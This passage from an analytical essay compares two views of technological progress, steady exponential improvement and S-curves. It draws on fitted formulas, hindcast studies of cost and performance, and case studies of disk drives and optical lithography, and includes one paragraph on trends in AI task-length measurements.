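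The survey also cannot test whether technologies slow down with age. Its formula has no term for time, and it gives each domain a single k based on patents from the whole period. The measured rates used to fit the formula also came from straight lines. If a domain had improved by 20% a year until 1995 and by 5% a year afterwards, the method would still give it one rate. Singh and colleagues assume constant rates based on the earlier studies, so their 1,757 estimates are not further evidence that rates are constant.

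### The group's reply to the S-curve

Singh and colleagues argue that the S-curves people have observed show improvement levelling off only in single components, companies or product generations, or over periods too short to show the long-term trend. They cite Christensen, who found that the flattening of individual components in his disk-drive data was specific to particular firms, and Henderson, who found that the flattening in the optical equipment used to print chips did not last. They add that most other S-curve studies are not long-term, and that a short stretch of a noisy exponential can look like an S-curve.

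The argument works well against cases like the naphthalene process, which levelled off. The orthoxylene process offered a higher maximum yield, and both processes arguably belong to one domain.

The reply would be less persuasive if the group could always attribute a slowdown to a component and count that component's successor as part of the same domain. The requirement that a domain use one body of knowledge limits this. For example, LEDs can't be counted in the trend for incandescent lamps, because they produce light in a different way. The group's incandescent series runs from 1883 to 1990 and still fits an exponential with an r² of 0.93. This is better evidence for the group's view than a fast-growing young domain would be, although the series has only nine data points.

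The objection that other studies are too short also applies to some of the group's own series, which cover less than 20 years. A series that ends before a slowdown begins cannot show it. Benson and Magee wrote in 2015 that none of the rapidly improving domains with records of more than 35 years had slowed appreciably, but they didn't report separate early and late rates that would let readers check. They also advised companies to monitor technologies at every stage of maturity for large, unexpected changes in the rate, which would be unnecessary if companies could rely on k to stay constant.

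Passenger aircraft are a difficult case for the group. They measured progress as the number of passengers multiplied by speed, and found a k of 12.2% from 1926 to 1975, with an r² of 0.98. If that rate had continued for another 30 years, the best airliner of 2005 would have scored about 39 times as high as the best of 1975. At the same speed, a plane with 400 seats would have had to grow to more than 15,000. No such plane exists, so progress on this metric must have slowed sharply after 1975.

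The slowdown on the group's chosen metric affected every manufacturer and lasted for decades, and it can't be attributed to a single component. Aircraft may have kept improving in other ways, such as fuel use or cost per passenger, and the group might get a steadier trend from one of those metrics.

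## Can a constant rate be told apart from the early part of an S-curve?

A constant rate of improvement and an S-curve are almost impossible to tell apart while performance is far below its ceiling, because the early part of an S-curve is very nearly exponential. A record that ends there fits Foster's view and Magee's equally well, and gives little idea of where the ceiling is.

### How the rate falls along a logistic curve

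The logistic curve is

Q(t) = L / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

where L is the ceiling, t0 is the year in which performance reaches half of it, and r sets how steeply the curve rises. The improvement rate k is the slope of ln Q. Writing E for exp(−r(t − t0)), we have ln Q = ln L − ln(1 + E), and the slope of that is rE / (1 + E). Since Q/L equals 1 / (1 + E), the fraction E / (1 + E) equals 1 − Q/L. The rate is therefore

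k = r(1 − Q/L)

On a logistic S-curve, the percentage rate of improvement falls from the start, in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. A technology at 1% of its ceiling has lost 1% of its original rate, and one at 50% has lost half.

Suppose the ceiling is 1,000, performance starts at 1 and r is 0.30 a year. The last column shows a technology that starts at the same level and improves at 30% a year forever.

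| Year | Performance on the S-curve | k | Performance at a constant 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 1 |
| 7.7 | 10 | 29.7% | 10 |
| 15.7 | 100 | 27% | 111 |
| 23.0 | 500 | 15% | 999 |
| 30.3 | 900 | 3% | 8,991 |

The S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential for about half the time it takes to reach 900. By year 15.7 performance has grown a hundredfold, but the two curves differ by only about 10%, well within the error of many historical records. Seven years later they differ by a factor of two, and seven years after that by a factor of ten.

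### What a straight-line fit can hide

The r² of an exponential fit can stay high even when the rate of improvement has changed a great deal. Researchers often use a high r² to support a claim of exponential growth, as Magee and colleagues did for their 28 domains.

If a technology's log performance rises by 0.20 a year for 15 years and by 0.10 a year for the next 15, its improvement rate has halved. Yet a straight line fitted to all 30 years has an r² of about 0.97, even though its slope of 0.15 is wrong for every year. If progress had stopped after year 15, r² would still be 0.80, above the 0.7 that Magee's group counts as good.

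This happens because r² compares the line's errors with the total variation in the data, which is large for a technology that has improved ninetyfold. An error that matters to a forecaster can be tiny by comparison. The S-curve in the table is an even harder case, because a line through its yearly values from the start to year 23 has an r² above 0.99 even though k has halved by then.

The pattern of the errors is more informative than their total. In the two-speed example, actual performance is 47% above the line in the middle of the record and 30% below it at both ends. Random noise would scatter the points above and below the line throughout, so this arch suggests that the rate has fallen.

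### Better tests

The simplest test is to fit separate lines to the first and second halves of the record and compare their slopes, which are 0.20 and 0.10 in the two-speed example. A structural break test is more formal and checks whether using two lines reduces the errors by more than chance would. Researchers who try every possible break date and keep the best one need a stricter standard of proof, because a long enough search will find an apparent break in pure noise.

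Another option is to add a curvature term:

ln Q = a + bt + ct²

The improvement rate is then b + 2ct, so the rate is falling if c is negative and rising if c is positive. This model suits gradual change better than a sudden break. Fitted to the two-speed example, the curve correctly shows a slowdown, but it shows k falling gradually from about 24% to 6%, when k actually dropped once, from 20% to 10%. If the curve is extended another ten years, it shows performance getting worse, so a curvature term is useful for detecting a change in the rate but risky for forecasting.

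All these tests need more data than most technologies have. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied cost records for 53 technologies and found that many had only 15 or 20 points. They also argue that shocks to a technology's cost accumulate, so progress after a bad year starts from wherever that year ended. They call this a random walk with drift. The usual assumption is that the cost returns to its earlier trend the next year.

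That makes a slowdown harder to prove, because a run of negative shocks can make a constant underlying rate look like a falling one. Suppose yearly shocks to log performance have a standard deviation of 0.15. The difference between the average growth rates of two 15-year halves then has a standard error of 0.15 × √(2/15), or about 0.055. A fall from 0.20 to 0.10 is only 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. So even a halving of the rate can go undetected in 30 years of data, and finding no significant slowdown in a short record is poor evidence that the rate is constant.

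### Why early data cannot locate the ceiling

A forecaster who already believes that a technology follows an S-curve still has to estimate its ceiling. Two logistic curves that start at 1 with r = 0.30, one with a ceiling of 1,000 and the other with a ceiling of 10,000, reach 19.7 and 20.0 after ten years, a difference of less than 2%. After 30 years they reach about 890 and 4,480, but by then the lower curve is close to its ceiling.

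Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain the problem in *Sigmoids behaving badly* by splitting growth into two parts. One part raises performance in proportion to its current level, and the other, which they call damping, slows the rise near the ceiling. Early data contain plenty of information about the first part but almost none about damping. They also build S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling. Before that point, even perfect measurements could not distinguish a ceiling of 1 from a ceiling of 5.

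They then tried the easier case, in which the forecaster knows that the curve is logistic. They took five noisy readings from before the inflection point of a curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. A real forecaster should expect less accurate results, because the method assumed that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer, and the errors in single trials were larger than the errors in these averages.

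The best-known estimates of this uncertainty come from Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis, who fitted logistic curves to some 35,000 sets of simulated data. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis 1994) reports that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling will be under 20% with 90% confidence. Modis later gave the confidence as 95%. That accuracy is useful, but in the example with a ceiling of 1,000, the data don't cover half the curve until year 23, when the improvement rate has already halved. The simulated data also came from true logistic curves, so the 20% doesn't include the risk that the technology follows some other path.

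The ceiling of an S-curve can be estimated much more accurately when the data cover more of the curve. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics (2024)* fits a logistic curve to all the crude oil the United States has produced by the standard method. The data cover 85% of the curve, and the ceiling is uncertain by only 2.8% either way. Forecasts of world oil production have been much less accurate. Sandberg and colleagues recount that the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that it would peak between 1985 and 2000, and that others have kept predicting an imminent peak while production has kept rising. Both cases concern oil extraction rather than the performance of a technology, but the statistical problem is the same.

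When estimates of the ceiling are wrong, they also tend to be too low. Sandberg and colleagues find that early fits usually put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow. He compensates by fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest ceiling, but his forecast for American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. For the spread of new products, Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, finds that the bias can persist even when the data cover 30% of the curve.

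A recent dispute about AI is probably an example of this bias. METR, a research organisation, measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete half the time, and an exponential fits its results with an r² of 0.98. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the same kind of data and put the inflection point in June 2025, about five months before the newest system in its sample. The two fits also measured error differently: METR's used logarithms, so a 10% miss counted equally for weak and strong systems, while the S-curve fit used the task lengths themselves, so the few strongest systems dominated it. Ge and colleagues presented the S-curve as a plausible alternative and said that the data alone could not rule out either pattern. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026)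 reproduces METR's chart with results up to May 2026. The chart still shows an exponential rise, so the June 2025 inflection now looks premature.

Forecasters can do better by using data from technologies that have already levelled off. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) assembled adoption records for 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and used the shapes of those curves to forecast new ones. Their central forecasts were typically within a factor of two even when a technology had reached only 5% of its eventual level, which is impressive given how little its own record contains at that point. But the method assumes an S-curve, which is reasonable for adoption, so it can't settle whether a technology's performance follows one.

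### Metrics with a built-in maximum

Improvement in a bounded metric, such as a test score or a tractor engine's work per gallon, has to slow as the metric nears its maximum. At a constant k of 10% a year, a score of 80% would pass 100% in a little over two years. So a slowdown in the score isn't evidence that the technology has matured.

Researchers can remove the bound by expressing the same results differently. One way is to track the error rate, the share of questions a system gets wrong. Another is to track the odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. If the score follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, rearranging the formula gives

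Q / (L − Q) = exp(r(t − t0))

The left side is the odds, and the right side is an ordinary exponential with a constant rate r. The error rate, meanwhile, falls by r × Q/L a year. With r at 0.30, one set of results gives three different answers:

| Score | Odds | Yearly growth in score | Yearly fall in error rate | Yearly growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 27% | 3% | 30% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 15% | 15% | 30% |
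| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3% | 27% | 30% |

Progress appears to be slowing when plotted as a score, speeding up when plotted as an error rate, and steady when plotted as odds. All three conclusions are valid. Researchers should choose a metric based on what it is for, before they see which one gives the straightest line. A company that pays staff to correct wrong answers, like the manager who pays to dispose of by-products, should probably track the error rate.

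Re-expressing scores as error rates works only if the stated maximum score is achievable. Suppose 5% of a test's questions have faulty answer keys, so that even a perfect system loses those marks. If a system's own mistakes halve each year, from 16% to 8%, 4% and 2%, its measured error rate goes from 21% to 13%, 9% and 7%. The yearly fall in measured error shrinks from 38% to 31% and then 22%, so steady improvement looks like a slowdown.

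METR's task-length measure also turns a bounded success rate into a score with no maximum. In Nguyen and Fithian's baseline version, a system's log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length, and its score is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. Tasks can always be longer, so the score can keep growing. But when Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of that relationship from the data instead of assuming a straight line, they found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the score from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A system's score could rise quickly through the easier range and then more slowly, even if its underlying ability improved steadily.

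## Which pattern forecasts better?

Forecasters who assume that costs change at a constant percentage rate predict them fairly well up to about ten years ahead, and can estimate their likely error in advance. Less evidence supports forecasts based on S-curves. In a five-year test on the performance of products on sale, a logistic S-curve did better than an exponential in one version and roughly as well in another, while a model of sudden jumps did better than either.

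These results come from hindcasts, in which researchers hide the later part of a record, forecast it from the earlier part and compare the forecast with what happened. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to the whole record, because a flexible formula can match the past closely and still forecast badly.

### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy sources and beer. The records covered 10 to 39 years. They compared six formulas, three of them simple:

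- Under Moore's law in its general form, cost falls by the same percentage every year. This is Magee's constant k, applied to cost.
- Under Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles.
- Under Goddard's law, cost depends on how much the industry makes in the current year, so progress comes only from economies of scale.

The other three were a version of Wright's law with a one-year delay and two formulas that each combined Wright's law with one of the others. For each technology and each possible starting year, the researchers fitted every formula to the earlier data and forecast all the later years. They measured errors in logarithms, so a forecast of twice the true cost counted the same as a forecast of half.

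Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law was worse over short periods, and Moore's law was slightly worse than Wright's over long ones. The formula that combined Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

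In Nagy and colleagues' forecast for solar power, the expected error grew from a factor of two 11 years ahead to a factor of about five 21 years ahead. Using data from 1977 to 2009, they predicted that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

The comparison shows that a constant rate forecasts about as well as its closest rivals. It doesn't show that a constant rate forecasts better than Foster's S-curve, because none of the six formulas tested was an S-curve.

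### Why production forecasts no better than the calendar

Wright's law is the closest of these formulas to Foster's view, because it ties progress to effort, measured by production. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested it against Moore's law on 51 technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though they gave it the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster has.

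Forecasts based on cumulative production and on time give similar answers because cumulative production usually grows at a steady rate. In their data, the cost of solar panels fell by 12.1% a year while cumulative production grew by 31.8% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.38, which is also the exponent they found when they fitted Wright's law directly. With that exponent, each doubling of production cuts the cost by 23%. Production doubled every 2.2 years, so this is equivalent to a 23% fall in cost every 2.2 years.

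The two laws disagree only when the growth of production changes. If cumulative production of solar panels grew half as fast, Wright's law would imply that costs fall by about 6% a year, while Moore's law would still imply 12%. Under Wright's law, a technology could therefore improve more slowly with age because its market had stopped expanding, even if it was nowhere near a physical limit. Nagy and colleagues say that their database has too few cases of changing production growth to tell the laws apart. Lafond and colleagues mention a 2008 test by Alberth in which Wright's law forecast far better than a time trend. But Alberth forecast a set number of production doublings ahead, whereas Lafond and colleagues forecast a set number of years ahead.

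### How wrong a constant rate should be

Farmer and Lafond asked how large the errors of a constant-rate forecast should be and whether actual errors are that size. They modeled cost as a random walk, in which the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant average amount plus a random shock.

Each forecast averages the five yearly changes between the last six yearly costs and extends that average from the latest cost. Only the first and last of the six costs affect the average, because the ones between them cancel out. The researchers made a forecast from every possible starting year in 53 technologies, after setting aside 13 others that showed no statistically significant improvement. They compared 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, with the real costs.

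The error has two sources. Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, m the number of past changes in the average, and τ the number of years ahead. Future shocks add K² to the expected squared error every year, or K²τ in total. The estimated average is also slightly off, with a squared error of K²/m. That mistake repeats every year, so after τ years the forecast is off by τ times as much, which adds K²τ²/m once squared. Together,

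expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

With K = 0.1, m = 5 and τ = 10, the squared error is 0.01 × (10 + 20), or 0.30. Its square root is 0.55, and exp(0.55) is about 1.7, so if the forecast is $10, the real cost will typically be between $5.80 and $17. Two-thirds of the squared error comes from estimating the rate from so few changes, and the rest comes from future shocks.

The real uncertainty is larger. A forecaster usually has to estimate K from the same five changes, which multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3). With five changes (m = 5), the squared error doubles, and the typical error in the example rises to a factor of 2.2. Shocks also tend to carry over from one year to the next. Farmer and Lafond's approximate formula, adjusted for this, gives a factor of about 2.7.

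Those figures are realistic for a technology whose cost falls by about 10% a year. The researchers found that volatility (K) rises with the rate of improvement, roughly as K = 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly rate, so a rate of 10% gives a K of about 0.1. At that rate, cost falls by a factor of 2.7 in ten years, which is also the size of the typical error. With six years of data, a forecaster can be fairly confident that the cost will fall but can say little about how far.

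The errors in the hindcasts grew with the forecast horizon as the formula implies, up to 20 years. That is good evidence for the random walk. The overall size of the errors is less convincing evidence, because the researchers chose the strength of the carry-over between years to match the errors they had observed. When they used the weaker carry-over they had estimated from the individual records, the predicted errors were too small.

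### Longer records and broken trends

The hindcasts also test whether rates stay constant. If a technology's rate never changes, more past data should always improve the forecast. In the example above, averaging 16 changes instead of five would cut the expected squared error from 0.30 to 0.16, and the typical error from a factor of 1.7 to 1.5. If rates change a lot, older data reflect a rate that no longer applies, and adding more of them eventually makes forecasts worse.

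Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors kept falling as they lengthened the window from 4 to 16 changes, by roughly the amount expected if the rates were constant. This is stronger evidence for Magee's view than a high r², because a forecaster who relies on an outdated rate makes larger errors. Their main results stop at 16 changes because fewer than a third of the records were long enough to go further.

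The test could still miss a gradual slowdown. Suppose a technology's rate of improvement falls by 0.2 percentage points every year, from 10% to 6% over two decades. Averaging 16 changes overestimates future progress more than averaging five does, but the longer average is so much less noisy that it still gives the better ten-year forecast, with an expected squared error of 0.23 rather than 0.32. The result is therefore good evidence against large, frequent changes in the rate, but weaker evidence against a gradual slowdown.

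The researchers also found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that, real progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, as Foster would have expected. However, only nine of the 53 records are long enough for even one forecast 20 years ahead, and the 79-year record for American milk accounts for about a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts. They report that giving every technology equal weight made no qualitative difference to their results, but nine technologies are too few to settle whether progress slows over such long periods.

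Some of the records contain clear structural breaks. Farmer and Lafond didn't model these breaks, but the measured errors include those from forecasts that missed them. They conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. That is reassuring for someone who forecasts many technologies, such as a government planning its energy research. It is less reassuring for an investor in a single technology, because the average error includes many technologies whose trends didn't break.

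### Steps and long waits

Sood and Tellis (2005) studied 14 technologies and found that performance often stayed flat for years and then jumped, which fits neither a smooth exponential nor a smooth S-curve.

In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues turned this observation into a model called Step And Wait. It uses the records of a technology and others to forecast how long that technology will stay at its present level and how far it will then jump. On average, it predicts a jump of about 12% after almost 20 years for incandescent lamps, and about 42% after 15 months for magnetic storage.

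They tested the model on 25 technologies from six markets, including lighting, computer monitors, printers and car batteries. For each technology, they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, such as lumens per watt for lamps or pixels per square inch for monitors. They hid the last five years of each record and compared how well several methods forecast them. The table gives the median error across technologies, in logarithms, for six of these methods.

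| Model | Path of performance | Error using past performance only | Error with extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Constant percentage growth | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Gompertz | S-curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Bass | S-curve, devised for sales of new products | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| No change | Flat | 0.24 | Not applicable |
| Step And Wait | Flat periods and jumps | 0.20 | 0.13 |

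An error of 0.45 means the forecast was typically off by a factor of about 1.6. For 0.27 the factor is 1.3, and for 0.20 it is 1.2. The extra information is the year a technology was introduced, its order of entry into the market, the number of competing technologies, and the number and spacing of its earlier steps.

All three S-curves clearly beat the exponential without the extra information, but the logistic and the exponential are almost level when the forecasts use it. The errors that Sood and colleagues list for individual technologies also show little difference between the two. The exponential was closer for 12 technologies, the logistic for 10, and they tied on the other three. The Step And Wait model's lead also depends on how error is measured. It tied with the exponential, the logistic and the Gompertz curve at 7% when the researchers expressed errors as percentages and used the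 extra information.

When the models used only past performance, the forecast of no change was more accurate than the exponential and all the S-curves. If a technology is improving, an exponential can do worse than a flat line only by predicting more than twice the improvement that occurs, so the exponential must have been far too optimistic for some of these technologies. Those technologies may have been maturing, as Foster would expect, or between steps. Five years of data can't show whether a technology has stopped improving or will improve sharply in the sixth year.

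The Step And Wait model's success is also compatible with a constant long-run rate of improvement. If a technology's steps and waits stay about the same size, its performance on a logarithmic axis looks like a staircase with a constant average slope. For magnetic storage, a step of 0.35 in the logarithm of performance every 1.25 years comes to 28% a year, close to the 31% that the researchers get from an ordinary exponential. Their model improves on the exponential mainly by predicting when the progress will come.

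Sood and colleagues conclude more boldly that Moore's law is a naive generalisation. Part of their case is that hardly any of the 25 technologies improved as fast as the popular versions of the law require. Magnetic storage, for instance, took 28 months to double, rather than the 18 usually claimed. This is a fair criticism of anyone who expects every technology to keep pace with computer chips, but not of Magee, who claims that each domain has its own rate and that most are much slower.

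### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from whether researchers measure cost or performance. A manufacturer can lower its costs a little every year by wasting less material or running its machines faster. The best performance on sale improves only when somebody launches a better product, so it moves in steps even if engineers make steady progress in the laboratory. Performance per watt can also reach a physical limit while the product's price keeps falling.

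Phthalic anhydride, the chemical in Foster's naphthalene case, is also one of the 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data, where its cost falls by about 8% a year over 18 years. The data's chemical records come from a book published in 1972, so this one probably overlaps with the years from 1958 to 1972, when research had almost stopped raising the yield. If so, the industry was maturing by Foster's measure while still improving by Farmer and Lafond's. The cost record is noisy, though, with yearly shocks about twice as large as the average yearly fall.

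The studies also define a technology differently. Sood and colleagues treat each physical principle as a separate technology, so cathode-ray and liquid-crystal monitors have separate records. A cost series follows a product however it is made, so a chemical company that replaces naphthalene with orthoxylene stays in the same series. A technology defined more broadly has more ways to keep improving. But this difference probably explains less of the disagreement than it seems to, because Benson and Magee's domains are often just as narrow as Sood's. Magee's group also separates incandescent lamps from LEDs and magnetic from optical storage.

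The length of the forecasts matters too. If a technology is halfway to its ceiling and improving by 2.5% a year on a logistic curve, an exponential forecast would be less than 1% too high after five years and 13% too high after 20. The five-year error would be hard to detect among the much larger ones in the contest. A five-year contest therefore can't do much to show which pattern fits slowly improving technologies, even those that are maturing.

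The five-year test is also much smaller, with one starting point per technology. Most of its test years fall between 2005 and 2009, so a single unusual period could affect many of the results. Some technologies were so new that they had almost no earlier data to base a forecast on. Liquid crystal on silicon monitors, for example, arrived in 2004, which left about one year of data before the test began.

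The scoring method alone can change which forecast does better. For example, a technology might have a 10% chance each year of jumping by 0.5 in logarithms, or about 65%, and otherwise stay the same. Its average improvement would stay constant at 0.05 a year, but there would be a 59% chance of no jump over five years. The table compares a forecast of no change with a forecast of steady growth at the true average rate.

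| Forecast for year five | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Steady growth of 0.05 a year | 0.30 | 0.11 |

The flat forecast has a lower absolute error because it is exactly right most of the time, but steady growth has a lower squared error, which gives more weight to large misses. Sood and colleagues reported median absolute errors and Farmer and Lafond averaged squared ones, so each group used a score that suited its own model. A company deciding whether to launch a product next year may prefer the flat forecast, while someone building a power station that will run for decades has more reason to worry about the jumps it would miss.

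### Later tests and forecasts

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods that extend past trends, describes a comparison of logistic curves, Moore's law and a Lotka–Volterra model. Ecologists use Lotka–Volterra equations to describe how species affect each other's growth, and forecasters apply them to technologies that compete or depend on one another. The researchers fitted the models to data from 1970 to 2000, and the Lotka–Volterra model's forecast was closest to the data for 2016. Forecasting 16 years ahead is a serious test, but the result could owe a lot to luck because the comparison used only one target year.

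Enough time has also passed to check a real forecast. Using solar panel prices up to 2013, when a watt of capacity cost $0.82, Farmer and Lafond expected the decline of about 10% a year to continue, which implies a price of $0.30 in 2023. According to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026), panels cost about $0.26 a watt in 2023, or roughly $0.23 in 2013 dollars. Prices therefore fell somewhat faster than the trend, but stayed well within the expected error of about a factor of two. This result supports the constant rate, but solar panels were already a well-known example of steady progress when the researchers chose them.

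Baumgärtner and Farmer consider Moore's and Wright's laws the two best statistical methods found so far for forecasting average global costs, but they say it's still an open question which method is best. They also show how a forecaster can use constant rates and still predict a slowdown, by forecasting the parts of wind and solar power's cost separately instead of extending the total. For solar power, the cost of panels and the other costs of building a plant have each fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. For wind power, turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the remaining construction costs, such as installation and permits, haven't fallen. If these rates continue, turbines will make up less of the total cost of wind power, and that total will fall more slowly.

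Suppose turbines make up half the cost of a wind farm and the other costs stay fixed. A 4% fall in turbine prices lowers the total by 2% in the first year. After 30 years at the same rate, turbines are less than a quarter of the total, and another 4% fall lowers it by only 0.9%. The total falls more and more slowly, although the rate for each part never changes. A single exponential fitted to the total cost of wind power would miss this slowdown. One forecast that treats the parts separately has electricity from wind costing about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and approaching a floor of about $35, while solar power falls to about $8.

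Their solar forecast depends on whether progress follows time or production. At current growth rates, wind and solar would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so production growth has to slow before then. Under Wright's law, that slowdown would put the cost of solar power in 2050 at $12 to $15 per megawatt-hour instead of $8. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast, so even the actual cost in 2050 may not show which law was right.

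## Why do components level off while whole fields keep improving?

Components level off because every design has limits. The field can still improve by a steady percentage each year, as long as a better component is ready whenever an old one reaches its limit. Disk drives and the machines that print computer chips both went through several such replacements. In both industries, experts also predicted limits that other engineers later passed.

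### How S-curves add up

Suppose a field goes through three components, each following a logistic curve with r at 60% a year. Their ceilings are 10, 100 and 1,000, and each reaches half its ceiling ten years after the previous one does.

| Year | First component | Second | Third | Best available | Its k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 5 | 30% |
| 5 | 9.5 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 9.5 | 3% |
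| 10 | 10 | 50 | 2.5 | 50 | 30% |
| 15 | 10 | 95 | 47 | 95 | 3% |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 500 | 500 | 30% |

The first two components level off, yet the best available performance rises tenfold each decade, or 23% a year. On a logarithmic axis, it rises in uneven steps. Shortly after year 6, when the second component overtakes the first, k jumps from about 1% to 54%. Readings taken once every ten years would fit an exponential curve perfectly.

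If each successor's ceiling is m times the last one's, and a new one follows every T years, the field's average rate is

k = ln m / T

If a successor arrives every ten years (T = 10) and raises the ceiling tenfold (m = 10), the rate is 23%. It would be about 12% if successors came every 20 years, and 11% if they came every ten years but raised the ceiling only threefold. The rate therefore stays constant only if successors keep arriving at the same intervals with the same proportional gains, or if longer waits bring larger gains.

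The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* argues that the S-curves of individual technologies can add up to exponential growth for a whole economy. This works only if the new curves get bigger in proportion to the total. If successive technologies instead reached ceilings of 10, 20, 30 and 40, a decade apart, the field would gain 100% in one decade, 50% in the next and 33% in the one after.

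The successor also has to start early enough and at a high enough level of performance. In year 0 of the example, the second component performs only a twentieth as well as the first, and someone has to fund six years of work before it catches up. If firms had waited until the first component had visibly stalled, and so developed the second five years later, the best available performance would have stayed near 10 until year 11. A successor that started closer to the first component's level would need fewer years of funding before it caught up.

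### Disk drives

Christensen looked for S-curves in disk drives in his 1992 study, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve*. His main measure was recording density, the amount of data that fits on a square inch of disk. It rose about 34% a year from 1970 to 1989, or roughly 260-fold, and showed no S-curve when he plotted it against time.

Meanwhile, manufacturers kept changing the design of the read-write head, the tiny device that records and reads data on the disk. They first machined heads from ferrite, a magnetic ceramic. Then they moved to thin-film heads, built up in layers much like the circuits on a chip, and later to magneto-resistive heads, which read data through changes in electrical resistance. Density kept rising throughout.

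Christensen found that firms judged the same component to have reached its limit at densities that differed by nearly a factor of ten. If nature had set that limit, firms should have reached it at about the same density. When density improves by 34% a year, a tenfold gain takes about eight years. A forecaster who relied on the most pessimistic firm's estimate of the limit would have set it far below what other firms achieved with the same component.

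Christensen argues that a forecast of maturity can fulfil itself, which would help explain why components level off. If a firm expected a component to mature and moved its engineers to the successor, its own records would show a convincing S-curve, while a competitor that kept its engineers on the old component would see no such curve.

The tenfold spread is good evidence that these plateaus were not purely physical, but beliefs may not explain all of it. A head's performance depends on the rest of the drive. A firm with smoother disks could run the head closer to the surface and get more density from it, so some firms may have reached their limits sooner. Christensen's steady 34% a year could also have required more research each year, as Moore's law did. Density growth later sped up and then slowed down.

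### A limit that a whole industry believed in

Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, studied optical lithography, which prints circuits on silicon wafers. A chipmaker coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called a resist, then shines light onto it through a mask patterned with the circuit. Smaller circuits run faster and cooler, so the main measure of a lithography machine is the smallest feature it can print. Henderson interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry and collected the costs and sales of every machine developed from 1962 to 1986.

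The smallest image a machine can focus, its resolution, follows a formula from optics:

resolution = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the lens collects. The factor k1, which is unrelated to the improvement rate k, covers everything else, including the resist and how well the factory controls the process. A smaller resolution is better, and engineers can reduce it by shortening the wavelength, enlarging the lens or lowering k1.

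In the late 1970s, experts took k1 to be about 1 and believed that the aperture could not go much above 0.167. The machines used light with a wavelength of 0.436 micrometres (µm), so their resolution was 0.436 / 0.167, or 2.6 µm. The experts thought it would be hard to use optical wavelengths below about 0.240 µm, which put the technology's limit at 0.240 / 0.167, or 1.44 µm. They expected X-ray or electron-beam machines to take over before the end of the 1980s.

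The 0.167 looked like physics too. A larger lens reduces the depth of focus, the distance above and below the wafer's surface within which the image stays sharp. Henderson gives it as

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / aperture²

Chipmakers at the time wanted a depth of focus at least three times the resolution. With k1 at 1, dividing the second formula by the first gives a ratio of 0.5 / aperture, so the aperture can't exceed 0.5 / 3, or 0.167. The wavelength cancels out, so changing the light source would not have allowed a larger aperture.

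The optics in this argument were right, but the numbers were based on the machines and factories of the 1970s. Chipmakers needed a ratio of 3 at the time. As their processes improved and they put more effort into controlling focus, they learned to work with a ratio of about 1, which allowed apertures up to 0.5.

The experts had also assumed that the machine's design would stay the same. The leading machines from 1974 to 1980 focused light with mirrors, and pushing that design beyond 0.167 was very difficult. Machines with glass lenses, which appeared in 1978, could go further. Nikon and Canon, which entered the industry in the early 1980s, made a series of breakthroughs in lens-making, which experts had considered a mature science. Meanwhile, better resists and tighter process control brought k1 down to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 under more controlled conditions.

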